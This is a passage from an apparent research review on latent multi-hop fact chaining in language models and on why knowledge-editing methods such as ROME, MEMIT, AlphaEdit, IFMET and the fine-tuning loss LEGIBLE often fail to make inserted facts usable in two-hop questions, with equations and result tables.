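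However, an answer that appears in an early layer may be a guess. Longer MQuAKE chains often have answers that are easy to guess, and a hidden state can encode "Europe" just because the question asks for a continent. Biran and colleagues removed questions that are easy to guess this way, whereas Liu and colleagues required only that the model also know the single facts. Patchscopes output from shallow layers also tends to mention common places by accident. Under one of the filters meant to remove these accidental mentions, the four-hop reversal in Llama3-8B shrank from 1.4 layers to less than 0.2.

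The two accounts may both be partly right. The sequential route better explains most two-hop successes, since the bridge entity appears before the answer on average and in the majority of individual questions. Direct association probably contributes more as chains get longer and models get weaker. The difference matters for propagation because editing the first hop can change the answer through the sequential route, but leaves intact any direct association between the question's words and the old answer. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls a combined fact whole, editing its parts will not update it.

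The causal evidence for sequential chaining is firmer in looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examined small models trained on artificial facts. The bridge entities became decodable in the order of the chain, and replacing one entity's representation changed the later entities and the final answer accordingly. When the replacement came from another question that reached the same entity by a different relation, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. Because these models were trained specifically on chains, the results show that a transformer can work this way, but not that ordinary language models usually do.

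### How often chaining succeeds

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) chain facts from the prompt and facts from memory with reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six Wikidata facts and removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link between entities that should be two steps apart. In the memory condition, they kept a chain for a model only if the model could recall each of its facts separately. In the prompt condition, they gave all entities invented names and added 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

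With the facts in the prompt, all three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. From memory, they answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops. The models could therefore chain the facts, but not reliably when they had to recall them from their weights.

Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy with invented names fell to 29 per cent at six hops. In a separate test, the prompt listed the connections of a random graph. The models could almost always name a neighbour of a given node, but they named a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. That task is harder than following a chain, because the model must also rule out the direct neighbours.

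Newer proprietary models chain facts better than older ones. Greenblatt (2026) tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. Gemini reached 34 per cent on three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

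Gemini and Opus achieved those scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's two-hop accuracy was 46 per cent. In a standard transformer, extra tokens give the model more positions to compute with but no more layers, so the improvement suggests that a shortage of layers isn't the only cause of failure.

Models still answer longer questions more accurately when they write out the steps. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-step questions that mix facts with arithmetic and offer four possible answers. GPT-5.4 scored 49 per cent when it answered directly and 71 per cent with chain of thought. On questions where the models got every separate step right, their direct answers were correct only about 60 per cent of the time.

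Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each and put the limit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five hops without written steps, against two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of questions, the model had to work out which inventor gave a city's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. When the question named the city, Belgrade, Astra was right every time and Sol 30 per cent of the time. When it described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right 20 per cent of the time and Sol never was.

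Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). A second run through the same layers would give the model another chance to retrieve facts from the early ones, as back-patching does. Subramani suspects that this explains the jump, while OpenAI attributes it to a more intelligent model. Looping alone doesn't guarantee that a model will chain facts well. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a small looped model learned to combine two facts but remained far from perfect, especially on facts that had never appeared in a two-hop training question.

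### How much this explains about inserted facts

Even if an insertion method gave a new fact the same standing as one learned in pretraining, most of these models would still fail many two-hop questions. The MQuAKE results give a rough estimate of how much of the error after an edit was already there before it. GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy fell from 40.5 to 7.0 per cent with MEMIT, so its error rate rose from almost 60 to 93 per cent, and nearly two thirds of the final error was present before the edit. The share is also above half in Shi's results.

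A general weakness at chaining facts may explain even more of the failure than that, because models sometimes answer questions about pretrained facts correctly without chaining. Many texts mention Yoko Ono together with "Imagine", so a model can learn the combined fact directly. No such texts exist for an inserted fact. But this weakness should explain less of the failure in models that chain well, such as Astra, which would make the effect of insertion itself easier to measure.

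The remaining third to a half needs a different explanation, and so does the pattern of failures. A general difficulty with two-hop reasoning doesn't explain why fine-tuned models do much better when the edited fact is the second hop, or why locate-then-edit methods seem to do worse there. It also doesn't explain why, as Balesni and colleagues found, models can combine a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one but fail to combine two fine-tuned facts. Nor does it explain why a model can learn of Prince's new sibling without learning that Prince is that person's sibling, since that inference involves no bridge entity.

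## Where do weight editors write a fact, and which questions can reach it?

Locate-then-edit methods do badly when the edited fact is the second hop, largely because of how they write a fact. They use a formula to change the weights, so one can work out in advance which questions the change will affect.

### How ROME chooses a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose where ROME should write by means of causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it knew, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the tokens of the subject, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one part of the network to its state in the clean run. If o is the right answer, the effect of that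 part is

IE = P(o | noisy subject, part restored) − P(o | noisy subject).

Restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers at the same token. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to write facts into a middle MLP layer at that token.

### Writing one fact as a key and a value

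In ROME, the key is the whole vector of activations that an MLP's first matrix and nonlinear function produce, and the value is what the second matrix, W, computes from it. In Geva and colleagues' account, a key is a single row of the first matrix.

To insert (Lena Hart, citizen of, Japan), ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Lena Hart" and averages the activation vectors at "Hart" to get the key, k. It then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "Lena Hart is a citizen of" with "Japan" when the layer outputs it at "Hart". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Lena Hart is a", so that the model still calls her, say, a novelist.

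The last step changes W so that k produces v*. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys already in use and those of V₀ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best least-squares fit between the two, which means that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. They look for the new matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk = v*. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for that condition, the minimum satisfies

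ŴK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ and ΔW for Ŵ − W, gives ΔW·C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition Ŵk = v* then determines Λ, and the result is

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Nobody has a list of all the keys in use, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula shows what happens to any other input. If a question produces the key q in the edited layer, the layer's output changes by

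ΔW·q = (v* − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

The first factor is the difference between the new value and the old one, which is the same for every question. The second is a single number that depends on how much q resembles k. An edit can therefore move the output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the question.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two coordinates, C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. The second factor is then the cosine of the angle between q and k, which is 1 for identical keys and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let the first output coordinate stand for "Italy" and the second for "Japan". Lena Hart's key is k = (1, 0), and the old matrix W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so Wk = (1, 0), which stands for Italy. The new value is v* = (0, 1), which stands for Japan. The difference v* − Wk is (−1, 1), so ΔW has the rows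 (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

| Question | Key | Cosine with k | Output before | Change | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt used for the edit | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (1, 0) | (−1, +1) | (0, 1) |
| A reworded question that names Lena Hart | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (−0.6, +0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| A question about the author of *Salt Road* | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | (0.6, 0) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) |

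The reworded question receives 60 per cent of the change, which is enough for Japan to overtake Italy. The question about the novel receives 10 per cent, and Italy stays well ahead. In a real layer, C is not the identity. Its inverse shrinks the directions in which ordinary keys are large, so an edit made at one key barely changes the output for another key that shares only common features with it. A cosine of 0.6 therefore may not produce exactly 60 per cent of the change.

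This arrangement helps when the edited fact is the first hop. In "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Lena Hart is", the edited layer receives a key close to k at the token "Hart", so it outputs something close to v*, which higher layers can use to look up the head of state. In "Of which country is the author of *Salt Road* a citizen?", her name doesn't appear, and the edited layer's key at "Road" is that of a novel. The model may work out that the author is Lena Hart, but it tends to do so in higher layers, too late to retrieve v* from the edited one.

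### Several layers and protected knowledge

To spread a change over a range of layers, MEMIT first searches for the hidden state that the subject's last token should have at the top of that range, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes. It then works upwards, changing each layer so that all of them contribute about equally. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the standard range as layers 3 to 8. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change in each layer as

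ΔW = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

where K holds the keys of all the new facts and M their target values. For a single fact with the same key and target value, this is ROME's change multiplied by a/(1 + a), with a = kᵀC⁻¹k. The push is a little weaker, but it has the same direction and the same dependence on the key.

AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change ΔW by a matrix P, which removes the directions that the keys of existing knowledge, K₀, occupy. If PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔW·P)K₀ = WK₀, so the old keys produce the same outputs as before. In practice P is computed from a sample, such as the 20,000 Wikipedia articles that Shi used, so the protection is approximate. The new fact can affect a question only through the part of the question's key that lies outside the protected directions.

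### Questions that name the subject and questions that don't

All three methods take their keys from the subject's name, so they should handle first-hop edits much better than second-hop edits. Shi tested AlphaEdit on MQuAKE's two-hop questions and split the results by which fact had changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues did the same for PMET, a refinement of MEMIT, in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024). The table shows the percentage of two-hop questions that the edited models answered correctly.

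| Method and model | First hop edited | Second hop edited | Both hops edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, GPT-J | 64.3 | 2.9 | – |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 9 | 10 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B | 39 | 12 | 2 |

Editing both hops is no easier than editing only the second, because the second edit still concerns an entity that the question doesn't name. Hard questions alone can't explain the low scores, because GPT-J scored 41.7 per cent before editing on the same questions for which PMET later scored 2.9 per cent.

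On a separate set of 213 questions with first-hop edits, AlphaEdit scored 0.46 to 0.53 across models, while fine-tuning scored about 0.30. The unedited models scored 0.51 to 0.54 on the original facts, so when the question names the subject, AlphaEdit makes a new fact almost as useful for the next step as a fact from pretraining. But the edited models answered only 60 to 66 per cent of the chains that the unedited models had answered correctly. Their overall scores were close because they also answered some chains that the unedited models had got wrong.

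### Moving the edit to a higher layer

If second-hop edits fail because the model identifies the subject above the edited layer, writing the fact in a higher layer should help. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-J in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, using ROME at different layers. They asked 240 two-hop questions with a first-hop edit and 359 with a second-hop edit. Example answers in the prompt encouraged the model to respond without intermediate steps. In the table, "Recalled" is the percentage of edited facts that the model gave when asked a reworded direct question. Layer 5 is the layer usually edited, based on causal tracing.

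| Edited layers | First-hop edits: recalled | First-hop edits: two-hop | Second-hop edits: recalled | Second-hop edits: two-hop | Average two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 and 20 | 95.4 | 27.5 | 60.7 | 6.4 | 17.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

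As the edit moves to higher layers, accuracy on first-hop edits falls and accuracy on second-hop edits rises. The rise is small, from about 14 questions to 36, but it happens while recall of the edited fact collapses. The two-hop score for second-hop edits goes from one twentieth of the recall score at layer 5 to more than a third at layer 20. This supports the idea that a second-hop fact is more useful high in the network and a first-hop fact low in it. That is a problem for any editor that writes to one place, because the same fact can serve as either hop.

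The rank-one formula also suggests why recall collapses. He et al. compared the keys that the same subject produces in the original editing prompt and in a rewording. The average cosine similarity between these keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. By the upper layers, the hidden state at a name contains much information from the surrounding sentence, so a key recorded in one sentence matches the subject's key in another less closely.

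Their proposed remedy, Redundant Editing, writes a copy of the fact into each of several layers. With six copies, average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. The gain came entirely from second-hop edits, since accuracy on first-hop edits fell from 28.3 to 23.3 per cent.

With six copies, however, specificity fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent on 100 facts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' data set of false facts for testing editors. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the correct object a higher probability than the newly inserted one. For example, after an edit that moves Paris to another country, the model should still place Marseille in France.

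That casts doubt on the improvement. A model that gives the inserted object for many different subjects will often be right after a second-hop edit without chaining the two hops. In the second-hop test, the six-layer edit also lowered recall of the unedited first hop from 74.9 to 50.1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with better reasoning.

The way He and colleagues combine the copies may be partly responsible. They compute each edit separately on the original model, so each is strong enough to change the answer alone, and then install all six together. They also measured how often the new object blocks the right answer after a first-hop edit, as when the model says "Japan" instead of "Naruhito". They removed that object from the model's output and counted the questions that became correct. With a layer-5 edit, 30 per cent of the answers that were correct after the removal had been wrong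 before it. The share was 56 per cent with six copies and 3 per cent with no edit.

### Shallow and deep retrieval of the same fact

He and colleagues treat layer depth as a matter of timing. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model retrieves the same fact from different layers depending on the question. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model outputs "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still outputs "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

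They first applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt in unedited GPT-J. In two-hop questions, the signal for the bridge entity, such as Spain, peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the question named Spain directly, no such peak preceded the answer. They then altered the hidden state at the last token so that the logit lens no longer showed the bridge entity. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the correct answer, but removing an unrelated word had no clear effect.

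In a third experiment, removing the bridge entity from MLP outputs in layers 17 to 21 reduced the signal for the answer in those same outputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when Spain is only implied, the model uses it at the last token to retrieve the capital from deep MLP layers, while a direct question relies on shallow layers at the token "Spain". The first two experiments support the idea that the bridge entity matters late in the pass. The third is weaker evidence for a lookup, because a lookup would depend on an MLP layer's input and the experiment changed only its output.

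The editing method IFMET writes each fact twice. The first edit uses an ordinary prompt, "The capital city of Spain is", and changes shallow layers. The second uses a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and changes deeper ones. On MQuAKE with GPT-J, multi-hop accuracy without chain of thought was 23.0 per cent with IFMET, compared with 11.2 per cent with PMET. When the edited fact came last in the chain, accuracy was 33.4 per cent with IFMET and 6.5 per cent with PMET. The unedited model happened to give the new answer to 7.0 per cent of those questions, so PMET alone had not improved on it.

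Variants of the method show that both the depth and the prompt matter:

| Variant | Multi-hop accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PMET, shallow layers only | 15.9 |
| IFMET | 28.4 |
| Second edit with the two-hop prompt, but in shallow layers | 15.1 |
| Second edit in deep layers, but with the direct prompt | 17.7 |

The last row fits the account of keys. Editing a deep layer with a direct prompt stores the fact under a key that a question about Barcelona or Picasso doesn't reproduce. One weakness of the test is that Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, so some prompts may resemble the test questions. A fact can be the second hop of thousands of questions, and it is uncertain how much editing with one two-hop prompt helps the model answer the rest.

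### From layers to pathways

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons instead of whole layers. It defines a neuron as one row of an MLP's first matrix together with the corresponding column of the second. It distinguishes value neurons, whose output directly raises the probability of the answer, from query neurons, whose output activates value neurons in later layers. A query neuron scores highly if its output vector has a large dot product with the row that activates a value neuron. In GPT-J, switching off the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 cut performance on two-hop questions by 46 per cent, and switching off those in layer 18 cut it by 62 per cent. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17.

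On this view, an editor must also update the components that retrieve the answer. ACE first edits the layers with the most important value neurons, using multi-hop prompts, and then those with the most important query neurons. On questions that the unedited model could answer, ACE averaged 46.5 per cent on GPT-J, compared with 37.0 for PMET. On Qwen3-8B, ACE averaged 58.2 and PMET 20.8. Skipping the edits to the three most important query layers lowered ACE's GPT-J score to 38.8, and skipping those to the two most important value layers lowered it to 34.0.

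The GPT-J average includes opposite results for chains with one edit and chains with four. With one edit, ACE scored 45.3 per cent and the older MEMIT 64.3. With four, ACE scored 43.3 and MEMIT 8.2. The question in a four-edit chain doesn't name the subjects of three of the edited facts, so the key account predicts an advantage there for a method that also writes to deeper layers. The exact layer positions are less trustworthy, because the paper places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but the model's last layer is 27, counting from zero.

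Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, also include attention. Their method, MCircKE, treats the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one attention head or MLP to another. To find the edges that matter for a chain, it compares a prompt about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with the same prompt about Lionel Messi. An edge's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the average gradient of the loss along a path from one to the other. MCircKE keeps the few thousand edges with the highest scores and applies LoRA only to the modules they connect. It trains only on the sentence that states the new fact.

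In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the early MLPs scored highly on two-hop prompts, but so did MLPs around layers 17 to 22 and both attention and MLPs near the top. Zhao and colleagues compared one two-hop question with the matching direct question and found that most of the additional components were in the middle and upper layers. An experiment on 1,000 cases shows how much the choice of components affects training:

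| Trained components | Edited fact recalled (%) | Multi-hop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLPs, no attention | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random edges, same number | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| Edges selected by MCircKE | 73.2 | 67.7 |

Training only the MLPs lowers recall slightly but reduces multi-hop accuracy by a third, so attention seems to contribute to propagation in a way the key-value account doesn't cover. On the full benchmark, multi-hop accuracy was 50.4 per cent with MCircKE, compared with 15.0 with ROME and 8.5 with AlphaEdit.

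MCircKE selects its edges with a multi-hop prompt built from a chain's original facts, and the benchmark then tests the edited version of that chain. An editor would not normally have this advantage, because in practice nobody knows in advance which questions will depend on a new fact. Zhao and colleagues found that the circuits for 200 different chains overlapped far more than random selections would, which suggests that one general circuit could serve many edits. They have not yet tested an editor that reuses circuits this way.

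### Does it matter where the old fact was?

The locate-then-edit approach assumes that the best place to write a new fact is where the model stores the old one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If the assumption is right, an edit should work better at layers where tracing finds a strong effect for that fact.

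For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability an edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

At layer 6 (counting from one), where ROME usually edits, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent presumably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrased prompts, a second model, other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to answer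 correctly despite noise added to the subject, a task that closely imitates the tracing experiment, but it still explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

They suggest that information about a subject accumulates over many layers and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. Likewise, IFMET's gain shows that writing "Hartford" into deep layers changes the answer to some two-hop questions, but it doesn't show that those layers held a second copy of "Madrid".

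Hase and colleagues' findings are compatible with the effect of depth in He and colleagues' experiments because the two groups asked different questions. Hase and colleagues' prompts all named the subject, and the paraphrases kept the name word for word, so the edited layer received a suitable key and its output only had to reach the end of the prompt. In a two-hop question, the edited layer must also come after the model has worked out the subject if the edited fact is the second step, or early enough for another lookup to follow if it is the first. A trace of the single fact doesn't measure the order of these steps.

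## What does fine-tuning write, and what does the next step read?

ROME and its successors write a fact into layers that their designers chose, under a key derived from the subject's name. In fine-tuning, gradient descent can instead change any of the trainable weights to make "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" more probable, so researchers can only find out afterwards what kind of representation it produced.

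Balesni and colleagues suggested that a hidden state learned for outputting a fact may not work as an input for retrieving another. When the model trains on that sentence, it learns a hidden state that raises the score of the word "Japan". To answer the two-hop question about her country's head of state, later layers must use Japan as an input to retrieve Naruhito.

Shi tested this idea on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B and concluded more specifically that fine-tuning writes the new object as a word to output, while the second hop needs to read an entity. "Reading" here means that later token positions use attention to take information from the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The bridge state is the hidden state at the last token of that phrase.

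### The same chains with old and new facts

Shi's main test uses 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE in which the first hop is edited and the second is not. The unedited model answers each question from its original facts, and the fine-tuned model answers the same question after the edit. Because both answers depend on the same pair of relations, this comparison is fairer than one between inserted facts and other known facts. The training settings are those that Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed for their own method in *CaKE*. An answer counts as correct if the model gives it when completing a sentence or when answering a question.

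| Model | Own facts, correct (%) | After fine-tuning, correct (%) | Chains correct before the edit that stay correct after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 37 |

Fine-tuned models scored 81 to 89 per cent when the answer was the inserted object itself. This shows that they learned the inserted facts and that the longer wording of a two-hop question doesn't by itself prevent a correct answer, but it gives little evidence about chaining.

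In 25 to 56 per cent of the errors on first-hop edits, the model answered with the new bridge entity instead of the requested fact about it. For example, it gave "Latvia" as an official language. Other errors fit neither the old fact nor the new one. After an edit that made Brian O'Nolan the author of *The Comedy of Errors*, the model gave "Oxford University" as the place where the play's author had studied. O'Nolan studied at University College Dublin, and Shakespeare is not known to have attended any university.

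### Which layers read the bridge?

To find out at which layers the second hop reads its bridge entity, Shi first used activation patching on unedited models, with chains outside the test set. After a chosen layer, Shi replaced the bridge state with the model's own state for the correct entity, taken from a sentence such as "This is about Italy". If the model then gave the right answer, the replacement came early enough for the second hop to read it. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of correct answers by layer.

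| Model | No replacement, correct (%) | Best layer, correct (%) | Country named in the prompt, correct (%) | Layers where replacement works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 20 | 34 | 2–10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 26 | 33 | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 20 | 22 | 6–12 |

All the scores are low because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second fact, and scored only one wording. The important pattern is that the scores fall back towards those in the first column in higher layers. A cleaner case is an invented relation, "holiday destination", in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where replacement in layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10 to 80 per cent, while replacement from layer 24 onwards never raised it above 17 per cent.

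In a second experiment, Shi looked for the layer at which each unedited model stops reading the bridge. Using 242 to 277 chains that each model answered correctly, Shi blocked all later positions from attending to the bridge from a given layer to the top. Shi defined the end of reading as the lowest starting layer at which at least 90 per cent of the answers stayed correct. In Qwen2.5 this was layer 24, where 99 per cent stayed correct, compared with 86 per cent when blocking started at layer 22. It was layer 18 in Llama-3 and layer 26 in Qwen3.

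Replacement can stop working around layer 10 while reading continues until layer 24 because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives. A state placed at layer 8 remains available to every later layer that reads it, while one placed at layer 20 misses most of the reading. Shi calls the full range of layers where reading happens the reading window, which runs from layer 2 to layer 24 in Qwen2.5.

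This account does not easily explain why blocking attention to the bridge, even from the early layers on, removed only 40 to 48 per cent of the correct answers in Shi's experiment. The models still got the others right without reading the bridge state in those layers. They may have recalled these answers from other words in the question, as Liu and colleagues propose for many multi-hop questions. A newly inserted fact has no such direct associations. Losing these shortcuts could therefore account for some of the drop from just over 50 to 30 per cent, and a badly written bridge only for the rest.

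### The bridge state after fine-tuning

The next measurement compares the bridge state in the test question with the state that the original model forms when it reads the new entity by name. If h is the bridge state and e the state for the named entity, the distance is

d = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

A value of 0 means e and h are identical, and 1 means the gap between them is as long as e. For example, if e is (3, 4) and h is (3, 1), the gap has length 3 and e has length 5, so d is 9/25, or 0.36.

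Shi recorded hidden states for 154 questions. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance from the new entity rose from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 after. The model had learned to output "Japan", but the hidden state for the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" had moved slightly further from the state that the word "Japan" produces.

Shi also found that the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 per cent of the questions before the edit and in 38 per cent after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning makes the new entity the nearer of the two somewhat more often, even though the distance to it grows. The measure is rough, however. Nothing in the model connects Lena Hart with Japan before the edit, so a precise measure would have given a figure near zero instead of 23 per cent.

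### Replacing only the bridge state

Distances can't show that the bridge state causes the wrong answers, so Shi tested this by patching the state. In models trained by plain fine-tuning or one of several variants, Shi replaced the bridge state at one layer of the reading window with the original model's state for the new entity and changed nothing else. This test used only sentence completions, on which the models score a little lower.

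On Qwen2.5, patching raised accuracy from 21 to 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to 54 or 55 per cent. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one at the same place gave at most 20 per cent, so the effect depends on which entity the patch contains. The table compares the patched models with the unedited ones.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
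| Fine-tuned, new entity patched in | 54–55 | 35–45 | 45–51 |
| Unedited, own facts | 51 | 43 | 45 |
| Unedited, new entity patched in | 68 | 57 | 58 |

This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the account. One vector at one position restores a fine-tuned model's performance to roughly the level it reaches with its own facts, so fine-tuning must have left most of the machinery for the second hop intact.

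The last row of the table suggests that Shi goes too far in concluding that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong. The same patch works better in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, by 13 or 14 points on Qwen2.5, 12 to 22 on Llama-3 and 7 to 13 on Qwen3. Fine-tuning must therefore also do some harm after the bridge, perhaps by making the model too likely to output the new object.

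Shi's patch brings in a representation of Japan from outside, whereas the self-patching of Dai and colleagues only moves states that the fine-tuned model itself produced. Shi's patch therefore shows that the later layers could use such a representation, but not whether the fine-tuned model holds a usable link from Lena Hart to Japan anywhere in its weights.

### A training loss for the bridge

If a poor bridge state is the cause, training the model to form a better one should make the fact usable, without any practice in two-hop reasoning. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, does this by adding two terms to the usual loss:

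L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep).

L_LM is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the sentence that states the fact and six paraphrases. The second term is the distance from above, applied during training:

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖².

Here s is the subject, Lena Hart, and o is the new object, Japan. The phrase d(s) describes the bridge, as in "Lena Hart's country of citizenship", and h_t(d(s)) is the hidden state, after layer t, of the model being trained, taken at the end of that phrase. The target e_t(o) is the original model's hidden state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan", after the same layer. Training averages the term over four descriptions. To produce them, the model takes a template such as "The capital of {} is" and generates nouns for the role of the answer, which Shi's program turns into phrases.

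The third term protects other subjects of the same relation:

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h_t(d(s′)) − h⁰_t(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰_t(d(s′))‖²,

where s′ runs over three other people with a citizenship and h⁰ is the state in the original model. Without this term, the pull towards Japan spreads to people who have nothing to do with the edit. In an earlier version with hand-written descriptions, Llama-3 kept only 8 per cent of the neighbouring facts without the term and 30 per cent with it.

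The weight w is 3, and t is the layer where reading ends. Training at layer 24 also changes the layers below it, whereas a patch that high in the network comes too late to help. In Qwen2.5, the bridge state moved towards the new entity from layer 8 upwards, and its distance fell to 0.16 at layer 24. When Shi instead aligned the bridge at the layer where reading starts, the state drifted away again, to 0.56 at layer 24 of Qwen2.5. Accuracy on the 213 questions was then 57 to 59 per cent across the models, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for the later layer. Choosing a layer separately for each model therefore helps, but most of the gain doesn't depend on it.

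The training text contains no two-hop questions. The table shows the results on the 213 test questions. Under the strict score, an answer counts only if it comes in the first clause and the output contains neither the bridge entity nor the old answer.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |
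| Own facts, strict score | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| Fine-tuning, strict score | 15 | 11 | 21 |
| LEGIBLE, strict score | 50 | 45 | 53 |

With LEGIBLE, an inserted fact supports the next step more often than the original fact did. On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE was right on 57 chains where the unedited model was wrong, and wrong on 22 where the unedited model was right. For 31 of the 213 questions, the correct answer happens to appear in the training text. Excluding these questions lowers accuracy to 57–66 per cent for LEGIBLE and 20–22 per cent for fine-tuning, while accuracy on the models' own facts stays at 50–53 per cent. LEGIBLE's advantage over the models' own facts shrinks to 7–13 points, but its advantage over fine-tuning hardly changes.

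About three quarters of the questions contain none of the training descriptions word for word, and LEGIBLE scores 62 to 69 per cent on those, so the gain does not come from rehearsing the test's wording either. LEGIBLE still damages many neighbouring facts, such as other people's citizenships, though fewer than plain fine-tuning does. Of the neighbouring facts that the unedited models knew, 46 to 66 per cent survive, compared with 26 to 42 per cent after plain fine-tuning.

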